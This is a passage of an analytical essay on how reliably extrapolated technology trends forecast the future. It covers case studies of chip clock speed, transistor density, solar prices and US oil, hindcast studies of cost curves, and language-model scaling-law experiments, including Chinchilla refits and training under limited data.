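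It is debatable whether the roadmap's figures were forecasts. The forum analysis *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* notes that the editions describe their numbers as targets, some of which had no known solution, but the foreword to the ITRS (2001) presented the document as predicting the industry's main trends. The analyst also found that the roadmap listed several reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling, but added the limit on power only in 2007. When the analyst asked Dennard whether the earlier figures had been wishful thinking, he declined to judge, saying that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

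Clock speed never returned to its earlier rate of growth. Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6 GHz in short bursts in 2023, which works out to growth of about 2.5 per cent a year since 2004. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to add cores instead, a move that the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes to the limits on power. Computers kept improving, but only software that could divide its work among several cores benefited fully.

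### Transistor density

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It continued to hold after Dennard scaling ended, even though chipmakers had also reached other physical limits. The insulating layer under the gate had become too thin, and they were trying to print features much smaller than the wavelength of the light they used.

The industry anticipated this in its 1999 roadmap, which described a "Red Brick Wall", a set of requirements with no known manufacturable solution that could block further scaling by 2005. In 2001 the working groups moved the possible date from 2005 to 2003. The 2003 and 2005 editions forecast that the number of transistors on a processor would double every three years after 2004, instead of every two.

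The 2011 ITRS recorded that processor technology had kept to the two-year pace and expected this to continue until 2013. From 2004 to 2010, doubling every two years gives an eightfold increase in density, while the predicted three-year doubling gives a fourfold one. The same industry forecasts were therefore far too optimistic about clock speed and too pessimistic about density.

Chipmakers kept making progress by changing materials, transistor shapes and printing methods. They stretched the silicon crystal so that current moved through it more easily. They also replaced the silicon dioxide under the gate with a hafnium-based material, which could be thicker, and so leak less, while having the same electrical effect. Work on such materials began in the mid-1990s, and Intel sold the first chips containing them in 2007. In 2011 manufacturers began producing transistors shaped as a raised fin,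 with the gate wrapped around it, instead of flat ones. For printing, they placed water between the lens and the chip, exposed the same layer several times, and from about 2019 used extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength.

Transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that rate took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, treats the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the chip industry's research spending by the wage of skilled workers. By this estimate, the number was 18 times larger in 2014 than in 1971, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it every decade. In this model, a research staff that stayed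 at its 1971 size would have been raising density by only about 2 per cent a year by 2014.

Extending the density curve meant assuming that research would keep growing too, and the curve itself could not show whether it could. Kressel describes how multiple exposures and special light sources made the most advanced chips so expensive that the cost per transistor began to rise, instead of falling as Moore's law had described. Density growth also slowed a little. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said the company's pace was closer to two and a half years than to two.

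### Solar modules

Solar panels follow an experience curve, which relates the price of a product to the total quantity ever made:

P = P₁ × X^(−b)

Here X is cumulative production, P₁ is the price of the first unit and b sets the slope. Every doubling of X multiplies the price by 2^(−b). For solar modules the usual estimate of b is about 0.32, which means the price falls 20 per cent with each doubling.

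Solar manufacturers ran short of polysilicon, the highly purified silicon from which most solar cells are made. They had long relied largely on scrap and surplus from the chip industry. Specialists could see that this would not last, and Woditsch and Koch argued as early as 2002 that the solar industry would need its own supply. When Germany raised its subsidies in 2004, demand grew much faster than producers could build new plants, which took two or three years each. The spot price of polysilicon rose from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008.

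Solar module prices stopped falling around 2004 and stayed between $3 and $4 a watt until 2008. Cumulative installations grew from roughly 4 gigawatts to 15 over those years, almost two doublings, so the experience curve implied that prices should have fallen by about a third.

In 2009 the energy economist Gregory Nemet published a test of whether such deviations were large enough to matter. He compared recent costs of wind and solar power with the range that earlier experience curves would have led forecasters to expect. Only solar was outside the range. By then the new polysilicon plants had opened and the financial crisis had weakened demand. Polysilicon fell below $100 a kilogram that year, and modules fell to about $2 a watt. Nemet had correctly detected a deviation, but it had begun four or five years earlier and was already ending.

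By 2012, installations had reached about 100 gigawatts. Extending the curve from the 2004 price gives $1.10 to $1.40 a watt for that quantity, and actual prices were below $1. A forecaster who ignored the shortage would have been nearly right about 2012, though badly wrong about 2008. The shortage even helped lower prices, because it pushed manufacturers to cut thinner wafers and waste less silicon.

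### US crude oil

In 1956, when American oil production had been growing for almost a century, the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast its peak. He reasoned that total production over time cannot exceed the amount of recoverable oil that was in the ground to begin with. If yearly production rises and falls roughly symmetrically, it peaks when about half of that oil has been extracted.

Hubbert's date for the peak in oil production depended on how much oil he assumed there was in total. With 150 billion barrels, he put the peak at about 1965, and with 200 billion, at about 1970. A third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years because consumption was growing so fast. Many experts thought there was far more oil. In the early 1960s, geologists at the US Geological Survey estimated 590 billion barrels, which would have put the peak decades in the future.

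U.S. oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day. Hubbert's higher case had predicted that date, but a lower peak. Public confirmation took a year or two. In the spring of 1972, the Texas regulator, which had held back the state's wells for decades to support prices, let them produce at full capacity, a sign that the country had no spare output left. Alaskan oil led to a second, lower peak in 1985, but by 2008 output had fallen to 5.0 million barrels a day.

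Then drillers combined two older techniques, drilling horizontally through layers of shale and pumping in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock. Companies in Texas had already made this method profitable for natural gas. Annual output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024.

Official forecasters were late to see the reversal in oil output, and they took much longer to grasp its size. The US Energy Information Administration publishes a yearly outlook whose main projection assumes existing laws and no surprises in technology. The 2005 edition projected that output would fall to 4.7 million barrels a day by 2025. The 2012 edition, published after four years of rising production, projected 6.7 million for 2020. Actual output that year was 11.3 million, despite the pandemic. The outlook did not project a return to about the 1970 level until its 2014 edition,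 which projected it for 2019. Actual output in 2019 was 12.3 million.

Hubbert's method worked for the oil that drillers of his time could extract. It failed as a forecast of all American oil because he treated the amount of recoverable oil as fixed, when it depended on technology and price.

### Telling the outcomes apart

| Trend | What ran short | When the data turned | When forecasters put figures on it | What followed |
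|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Room to lower the voltage | 2003–2005 | 2005; official roadmap 2007 | Permanent break |
| Transistor density | Thin insulators, fine enough printing | No break at the forecast date | Forecast a slowdown too early | Renewal at rising cost |
| Solar module prices | Polysilicon | About 2004 | 2009 | Pause, then return |
| US crude oil | Oil that existing methods could extract | 1970, then 2008 | About 1972, then 2012–2014 | Decline, then reversal |

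A forecaster at the time could have asked whether a higher price would bring out more of the scarce input. For polysilicon it clearly would, because silicon is one of the most common elements in the earth's crust and buyers were paying many times what it cost to purify. No price could change how transistor leakage depends on temperature. Even where a high price makes new supply more likely, a forecaster can't tell from the price how long that supply will take to arrive. The price of oil rose about tenfold in the 1970s, yet American output outside Alaska did not recover for decades.

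Another useful sign is whether a substitute already works somewhere. Researchers had been developing hafnium-based insulators for a decade before chipmakers needed them, and shale gas was a commercial success before shale oil. When processors hit an earlier power crisis in the 1980s, the industry switched to CMOS, a type of circuit invented in 1963 that used about a tenth of the power. No such replacement was available when power became a problem again. A standard textbook by Jan Rabaey correctly noted that no new technology seemed to be around the corner. But that sentence was already in the 1995 edition, nine years before Intel gave up on 4 GHz, so a reader who acted on it then would have missed most of a decade of growth.

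It also matters whether customers need that particular curve to continue. Buyers wanted faster computing and had little reason to care whether it came from higher clock speeds or more cores, so investment shifted to cores. More cores needed more transistors, which gave the industry a strong reason to keep paying for density. AI developers could likewise let the pretraining loss curve break permanently if RL or inference-time compute became a cheaper way to improve capability.

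A shortage of AI training text resembles Hubbert's oil case, because how much text is usable depends on methods such as better filtering or repeated training on the same text. A shortage of data centres looks more like the polysilicon shortage and should ease as construction catches up. These comparisons suggest which outcome to look for, but they are too loose to give a probability.

### How far famous cases can be trusted

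These signs are much easier to see after the event. The Red Brick Wall included both kinds of leakage, the current that passes through the insulator and the current that flows when a transistor is switched off. According to the forum analyst, articles from 2000 focused mostly on the first, which engineers went on to solve. The second stopped the voltage from falling. Both problems were known and neither had a ready solution, so a forecaster in 2000 would have struggled to say which would matter more.

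In hindsight, a coincidence can also look like a prediction. In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi concluded that leakage would remain fairly unproblematic until 2004, the year Intel dropped its 4 GHz chip. But their guidelines only ran to 2004, so they probably gave that date more because the guidelines ended there than because they expected trouble then.

The dates depend on the source. Sutter put the bend in clock speeds at the start of 2003, Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) at around 2005, and Shape of Code at 2007. The official roadmap was four years late by Sutter's date but not late by Shape of Code's. The choice of chip matters too, since a server processor that IBM sold in 2007 ran at 4.7 GHz, the roadmap's revised figure for that year.

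Density has the same problem. Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry had reached the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, a year ahead of the 1999 roadmap. Two years later the ITRS used a stricter definition of production, which required customers to have approved the product. That moved the date to 2002 and put the industry exactly on schedule. In 2003 companies also advertised "90 nanometre" processes whose metal lines had a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 110 to 120 nanometres.

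The most serious limit of these four cases is selection bias. People remember these trends because something dramatic happened to them or because experts were conspicuously wrong. People seldom discuss trends whose suppliers quietly replaced a scarce material, or trends that faded before they became well known. The four cases therefore show that each outcome is possible, but not how common it is. Estimating the break rate r requires large samples of technologies chosen without regard to what happened to them.

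## How extrapolated trends performed across dozens of technologies

Researchers connected with the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford have built samples much larger than four. They collected yearly costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and checked how well a simple extrapolation would have predicted them. They mostly used whatever data they could find. Choosing products by available data is better than choosing them by fame, but it also introduces biases.

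*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested extrapolation on 53 technologies using hindcasts, which apply a forecasting rule to data up to a past date and score the forecast against what followed. Suppose a product cost $100 in 1960 and $60 in 1965. The six yearly costs give five yearly changes, which average −0.102 in natural logarithms, where a constant percentage fall is a straight line. Extending that line from the 1965 cost gives a forecast of $36 for 1970. If the actual cost was $45, the error is ln(45/36), or 0.22.

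The forecaster repeats this for every later year in the record, then moves the starting point to 1966, drops the 1960 cost and begins again. Finally, the forecaster divides each error by the product's volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly changes over the same five years, so that errors from very different products can be pooled. An error of 0.22, for example, is enormous for neoprene rubber, whose volatility over its full record was 0.02, but modest for memory chips, at 0.38. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts this way, looking up to 20 years ahead. The forecasts overlap heavily, so they contain much less evidence than 6,391 independent forecasts would, and Farmer and Lafond had to account for this in their significance tests.

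### Six rules compared

In the first large comparison, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six rules on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production, as in the experience curve for solar modules.

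Theodore Wright proposed his law in 1936 to describe the cost of building a given model of aeroplane in a given plant. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, he considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. In that form, the law resembles a scaling curve, which also holds the method fixed. Later researchers applied the law to whole industries whose designs kept changing, so their curves partly resemble trend lines.

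Of the other four rules, one replaced cumulative production with annual production, one used both, one combined Wright's law with Moore's, and one was Wright's law with a year's delay. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's was close behind. The rule based on annual production did worse at short horizons. The rule combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When a series has only 15 or 20 points, an additional constant can easily make forecasts worse.

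Accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules.

### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treated each series as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if the cost is above the old trend line, the forecast starts from the current cost. Someone who fits a straight line through all the data would instead expect the cost to return to that line. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

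The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Each future year adds a new shock with variance K², so t years add tK². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past changes, which leaves an error with variance K²/m. That error repeats every year, so after t years it is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large. The total is

variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m)

With m = 10, the bracket is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 at one year, 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 at five years and 10 + 10 = 20 at ten. The typical error is K times the square root of the bracket. If K is 0.1, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.3 after five and 1.6 after ten. Since m counts year-to-year changes, m = 10 requires eleven years of data. The table gives the bracket for other lengths of record.

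| Years ahead | 4 years of data (m = 3) | 5 years (m = 4) | 11 years (m = 10) | 34 years (m = 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 13.0 |

The two sources of error are equal when t = m. With five years of data, as in many AI series, uncertainty about the true slope is the larger source of error in any forecast more than four years ahead, but it hardly matters one year ahead.

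More frequent measurements don't improve the estimate of drift much. In a random walk, that estimate depends only on the first and last points, so fifty models released over four years give little more information about drift than five would. More frequent measurements do improve the estimate of K, which is also unreliable when the record is short. When K is estimated from the same few yearly changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², rises by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.3 for m = 10, 3 for m = 4, and infinite for m = 3.

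The real errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. Adding the amount of autocorrelation that best fits the real errors changes 1.1, 7.5 and 20 to roughly 1.1, 13 and 35. There was also some evidence that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few series were long enough to test this.

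Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so a technology whose cost halves every year would have a K of about 0.55. With five years of data, the central forecast is that it will be 32 times cheaper in another five years, but the range within one standard deviation runs from about 5 to about 200 times cheaper. There is roughly a one in six chance that it achieves less than half of the five halvings forecast. These figures use the simple formula, which treats K as known, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty.

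### Which technologies are in the sample

Applying these numbers to AI assumes that AI resembles the technologies in the sample, but 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series stop just before the 1973 oil crisis made the raw material of many plastics and fibres far more expensive. Forecasts made just before the crisis would have been a good test of what happens to a trend when an input runs short.

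Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series and discarded 13, including nuclear power, crude oil and refined sugar, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. Nobody forecasting at the time could have applied that filter, because the later data did not exist yet. A product whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably have failed it, so the filter removes some of the breaks in trend that forecasters most want to know about. The original 66 series also left out technologies that faded too early to leave a decent record.

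Other breaks remain in the data, but appear only as larger errors. The polysilicon shortage, for instance, made solar prices look more volatile and so widened the forecast range for solar modules. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks happen too rarely and on too small a scale to make forecasting useless. Their results support this, because forecast errors shrank as the length of record, m, rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as they would have if the trends had been steady. Pesaran and Timmermann showed that old data makes forecasts worse after a large break, so large breaks can't have been very common in this sample.

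That is reassuring about an average technology in an average year, but much less so when we already know an input is running out, because the hindcasts pool calm periods with shortages and don't report the error for shortages separately. They also don't count breaks, so we can't get the break rate r from them.

Nearly all the series measure cost, which is easier to extrapolate than capability. A kilowatt-hour is the same product every year, and its cost can keep halving for a long time. But loss and benchmark scores both have limits, and it isn't obvious what one unit of capability would be. The hindcasts are probably a better guide to the price of running a model of a given ability than to what the best model will be able to do.

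### Time or cumulative production

If production slows down, costs keep falling on schedule under Moore's law but fall more slowly under Wright's. Forecasters who extend an AI trend line make Moore's assumption, and those who use a scaling curve with projected inputs make something like Wright's. Yet the two laws have forecast almost equally well, because production has usually grown exponentially. The economist Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that the two laws are equivalent under that condition.

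Suppose cumulative production X grows exponentially at rate g, so that X is proportional to e^(gt), and cost falls exponentially at rate a, so that cost is proportional to e^(−at). Eliminating t gives

cost ∝ X^(−a/g)

This is Wright's law with exponent a/g, and it appears whether or not production affects cost. For solar modules, cost fell at 0.121 a year and cumulative production grew at 0.318, which gives an exponent of 0.38. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) measured the exponent directly in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and also got 0.38.

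Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 products. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true future production, a considerable advantage. Wright's law uses cumulative production, which smooths out the booms and slumps that would make the two laws' predictions differ. If yearly production grows at about 10 per cent with a volatility of 10 per cent, cumulative production grows with a volatility of only about 2 per cent, which is very hard to distinguish from a steady trend over time.

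Other researchers took firm sides. Stephan Alberth found in 2008 that experience curves were vastly superior to time trends. Funk and Magee pointed to technologies that improved greatly before anyone produced them commercially. William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that Wright exponents are generally too high when researchers ignore progress that comes from elsewhere, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019). Lower prices can also cause higher production, because people buy more. The fitted curve could look excellent despite any of these problems.

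Separating the effect of experience from the effect of time requires production that doesn't grow exponentially. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses data on American military production in the Second World War, which shot up and then fell because of events on the battlefield rather than changes in price. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. Across several hundred products, growing experience and the passage of time each explained roughly half of the fall in cost, with large differences between products.

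If that split held generally, halving the growth rate of cumulative production would slow the fall in cost by about a quarter, compared with half under Wright's law and not at all under Moore's law. A wartime factory is very different from an AI laboratory, so the proportions may not apply to AI. But the experiment shows that we can't tell from a good fit to exponential growth what will happen when the growth stops, and AI inputs have grown exponentially for most of the period that forecasters extrapolate from.

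### Forecasts that have met the future

Some of these extrapolations are now old enough to check. Farmer and Lafond expected the cost of solar modules to fall by about 10 per cent a year from $0.82 a watt in 2013, which implies about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives the typical 2023 cost as $0.26, in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that outcomes for renewable energy have typically fallen within the 95 per cent intervals of this family of forecasts.

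The large economic models that climate researchers use did much worse than extrapolated trends and substantially overestimated future renewable costs. For several decades, experts on American nuclear power forecast costs that were too low by a factor of about three. These errors are a reason to give a plain trend some weight even when experts have good arguments that it will change.

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then, which will test the extrapolated trends harder. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower growth. They regard the choice between the laws as an open question, and the gap is small compared with the uncertainty of either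 forecast. Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, which has its own problems. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard way of fitting S-curves to the spread of a technology.

For wind power, Baumgärtner and Farmer predict a slowdown that a single curve fitted to the total cost would miss. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4 per cent a year, but the combined cost of installation, other equipment and permits has not fallen in decades, probably partly because bigger turbines are harder to install. The two costs are now similar, and because only one is falling, the total falls more and more slowly, as loss does when a language model keeps growing after its supply of fresh text runs out. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35.

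## Pretraining experiments with plentiful and with limited data

The hindcasts cover whole industries, where inputs and methods change together. Researchers who train language models can hold the method fixed and vary only the size of the model and the amount of text. They can also withhold text to see what a shortage does. These experiments are the most direct test of a curve of loss against inputs, but most are small, and the first influential set led to advice that other researchers overturned two years later.

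### How to divide the compute

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and they estimated the best division of compute between model size and text in three ways. In the first, they trained models of several fixed sizes on varying amounts of text and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed the compute budget and varied the model size. Models too small or too large for the budget had higher losses, so the losses formed a U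 with the best size at the bottom. In the third, they fitted the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the runs and calculated the best division from its constants. The three methods gave exponents of about 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of the best model size with compute, so model size and text should grow at roughly the same rate.

The two recommendations are similar for a small increase in compute but diverge quickly as the increase grows. For a thousandfold increase, Kaplan's exponents imply a model 155 times larger and 6.5 times as much text, while equal growth means a model 32 times larger and 32 times as much text.

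Hoffmann's formula gives an estimate of how much the old advice raised loss. It attributes 0.05 of Gopher's loss to the model's finite size and 0.25 to the finite amount of training text. For Chinchilla, a smaller model that used the same compute on more text, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16. The total falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and by the same formula a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute. Chinchilla also scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, which was over 7 points more than Gopher. A forecaster in 2021 who expected developers to keep following the old advice would have underestimated how well a model trained with a given amount of compute could perform.

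Researchers have since found several reasons for the discrepancy. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, regardless of its length. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they also extrapolated from the early part of training, which favoured large models trained for few steps. Porian and colleagues (2024) doubted that the schedule mattered so much. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary of the debate in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), Porian's group attributed the discrepancy to how Kaplan's group counted compute, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and settings that needed retuning at each scale.

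Another cause is the choice of which parameters to count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. This hardly matters for a large model but understates the size of a small one. For example, the smallest model in Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, has 16 million parameters, of which about 12 million convert tokens to numbers and back. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the share is only a tenth. The largest model is 71 times the size of the smallest if all parameters are counted, but about 280 times the size if those tables are left out. Anyone who left them out would think that the best model size grows faster with compute than it does.

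The errors came from how researchers measured small models, and extrapolation magnified them. Loss kept falling smoothly as model size and the amount of text increased, and none of these explanations involves a break in the curve.

### Many curves fit the same runs

Hoffmann's constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper by reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss. They excluded five runs that used very little text for the size of the model and that no version of the formula fitted well, then refitted the constants to the other 240.

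The published constants fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. Hoffmann's group had estimated β as 0.2849 but printed 0.28. Because β is an exponent on a number in the hundreds of billions, this rounding inflates the penalty for finite text by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The other cause was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. This also made the margin of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

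Hoffmann's formula had implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, but the group's other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. The refitted formula also gives about 20, which resolves the discrepancy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens survives various changes to the original data and analysis. The advice is less certain for training runs far larger than those in the experiments. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40.

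Even a perfect fitting program would leave several curves that fit the data about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs, looked for constants that fitted them at least as well as those from the usual procedure, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 at best and 146 at worst. Poor optimisation explained some of this difference, since the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 per cent. But on an artificial dataset, they found two curves provably within 1 per cent of the best fit that still differed by a factor of 75.

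These factors matter less than they seem to when forecasting loss, because the curves are so shallow that a small disagreement about loss translates into a huge one about compute. But they matter fully when forecasting when, or at what cost, a model will reach a particular loss.

The form of the equation is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) compared Hoffmann's formula with one in which the penalties for finite models and finite text interact. On one large set of runs, both formulas explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. Hoffmann's formula had about three times the error of the other when predicting results for models larger than those in the fit. On the most distant predictions, the two did almost equally badly.

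### How large the errors usually are

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the training records of 485 models from more than 40 families, each sharing an architecture and a type of training text. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to the smaller models in these families and checked each law against the largest model in its family.

The best laws were typically off by about 4 per cent in predicting the loss. It would be hard to do much better, because training the same model twice from different random starting points can change its loss by up to 3.5 per cent. Extrapolating was more accurate than assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best of the smaller ones, which would have given an average error of 18 per cent.

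In the Pythia family, scaling laws could still predict the loss of a model 34 times larger than any in the fit. The choice of models to fit mattered more than this gap in size, because one unlucky training run could make a law inaccurate, and Choshen and colleagues found no reliable way to identify such a run in advance. They suggest using at least five models and discarding data from the first 10 billion tokens of each run, when the loss is still erratic. For OPT and Pythia, discarding this data cut errors from over 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent.

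They also tried borrowing the constants for model size from another family, as a forecaster must do when a developer publishes little. In the OLMo family, predictions for a 7-billion-parameter model based on runs of a 1-billion-parameter model were off by less than 1 per cent. In the OPT family, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 15 per cent when the largest model in the fit had 30 billion parameters, and by 37 per cent when it had 8.7 billion.

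A 4 per cent error in the loss is large compared with the part of the loss that developers can still remove. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.94, so 4 per cent is 0.08, nearly a third of the 0.25 that lies above Hoffmann's estimate of the irreducible loss. By the same formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.08 would take roughly twelve times the compute.

### Fifteen trillion tokens and no more

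Suppose that developers have 15 trillion tokens of fresh text, about what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, and can never get more, but can make their models as large as they like. As N grows, the loss approaches the floor E + B/D^β. With Hoffmann's published constants, the second term is

410.7 / (15 × 10^12)^0.28 = 410.7 / 4,890 = 0.084

With the refitted constants it is

2,085.43 / (15 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 2,085.43 / 66,000 = 0.032

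The table adds Hoffmann's constants before rounding, and the refit that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they kept the five awkward runs.

| Constants | E | B | β | Penalty at 15 trillion tokens | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 1.69 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 1.77 |
| Hoffmann, before rounding | 1.693 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 1.77 |
| Refit, 240 runs | 1.817 | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 1.85 |
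| Refit, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 12,530 | 0.452 | 0.014 | 1.90 |

The penalty for the shortage varies sixfold across the fits, and the fits with a small penalty have a higher irreducible loss (the lowest loss possible).

Yet these curves can agree almost perfectly where there are data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, Hoffmann's unrounded constants and the 240-run refit both predict a loss of 2.53. Limited text accounts for 0.48 of that loss by Hoffmann's constants and 0.36 by the refit. The refit makes up the difference with a higher E, the floor that the loss approaches as parameters and text increase. Runs with modest amounts of text can't easily distinguish a low floor that the loss approaches slowly from a higher one that it approaches faster. The largest dataset in the experiments had 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the 15 trillion in the earlier example.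 The standard error of E in the refit is 0.03, about as large as the whole penalty for limited text in that example.

The choice of constants affects how much a forecaster should worry about running out of text. If developers had 150 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the lowest possible loss would fall by 0.040 with Hoffmann's published constants but by only 0.018 with the refit. The blogger dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, used the published constants to argue that if usable text ran out at about 10 trillion tokens, no amount of compute could bring the reducible error below about 40 per cent of that of the best models at the time. With the refitted constants, the same calculation gives about 23 per cent for Chinchilla.

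The fits agree better about model size. With either set of constants, a model with 400 billion parameters would have a loss about 0.045 above the floor. The gap would be about 0.02 for a model ten times larger and about 0.01 for one a hundred times larger. If the formula holds, making models bigger while keeping the data fixed at 15 trillion tokens would reduce loss only slightly.

A forecaster can rely on that conclusion because it holds whichever fit is right. Conclusions about the value of more text depend on the fit, so presenting them with a single set of constants would be misleading. Published losses from other developers can't show which fit is right, because the constants describe DeepMind's own collection of text, split into tokens in its own way.

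### Reading the same text again

The calculation assumes that the model sees each token once. Developers who run short of text can train on it again, and each full pass is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, to test how repetition affects performance. For a fixed amount of compute, training for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. With more repetition, the benefit of additional compute eventually fell to zero.

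They described this by replacing D in Hoffmann's formula with an effective amount of text:

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant, estimated at about 15, that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times as much as one, and sixteen are worth about 10.6 times as much. The limit is about 16 times, however many epochs are run. By this estimate, repeating the 15 trillion tokens above endlessly would roughly halve the penalty of 0.084.

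In the formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful, which is a flaw when forecasting a severe data shortage. Real models overfit with too many epochs, and their loss on new text rises. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out that Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the runs in which this happened before fitting their law.

Lovelace and colleagues kept such runs. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their formula treats repeated tokens as if they were fresh but adds a separate penalty for overfitting, which in its simplest version is

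P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text. With P as its only adjustable constant, this formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss among runs with repeated text, compared with 58 per cent for Muennighoff's formula. A version with four adjustable constants, in which each extra epoch does more harm than the one before, explained over 99 per cent.

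For a model with about 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens, the four-constant fit implies that eight epochs reduce the penalty for finite text from 1.41 to 0.58, just as fresh text would. Overfitting adds back about 0.13, so the loss still falls by about 0.7. Going from eight epochs to sixteen reduces the text penalty by only another 0.15, while the harm from overfitting rises by about 0.34, so the loss rises by roughly 0.2.

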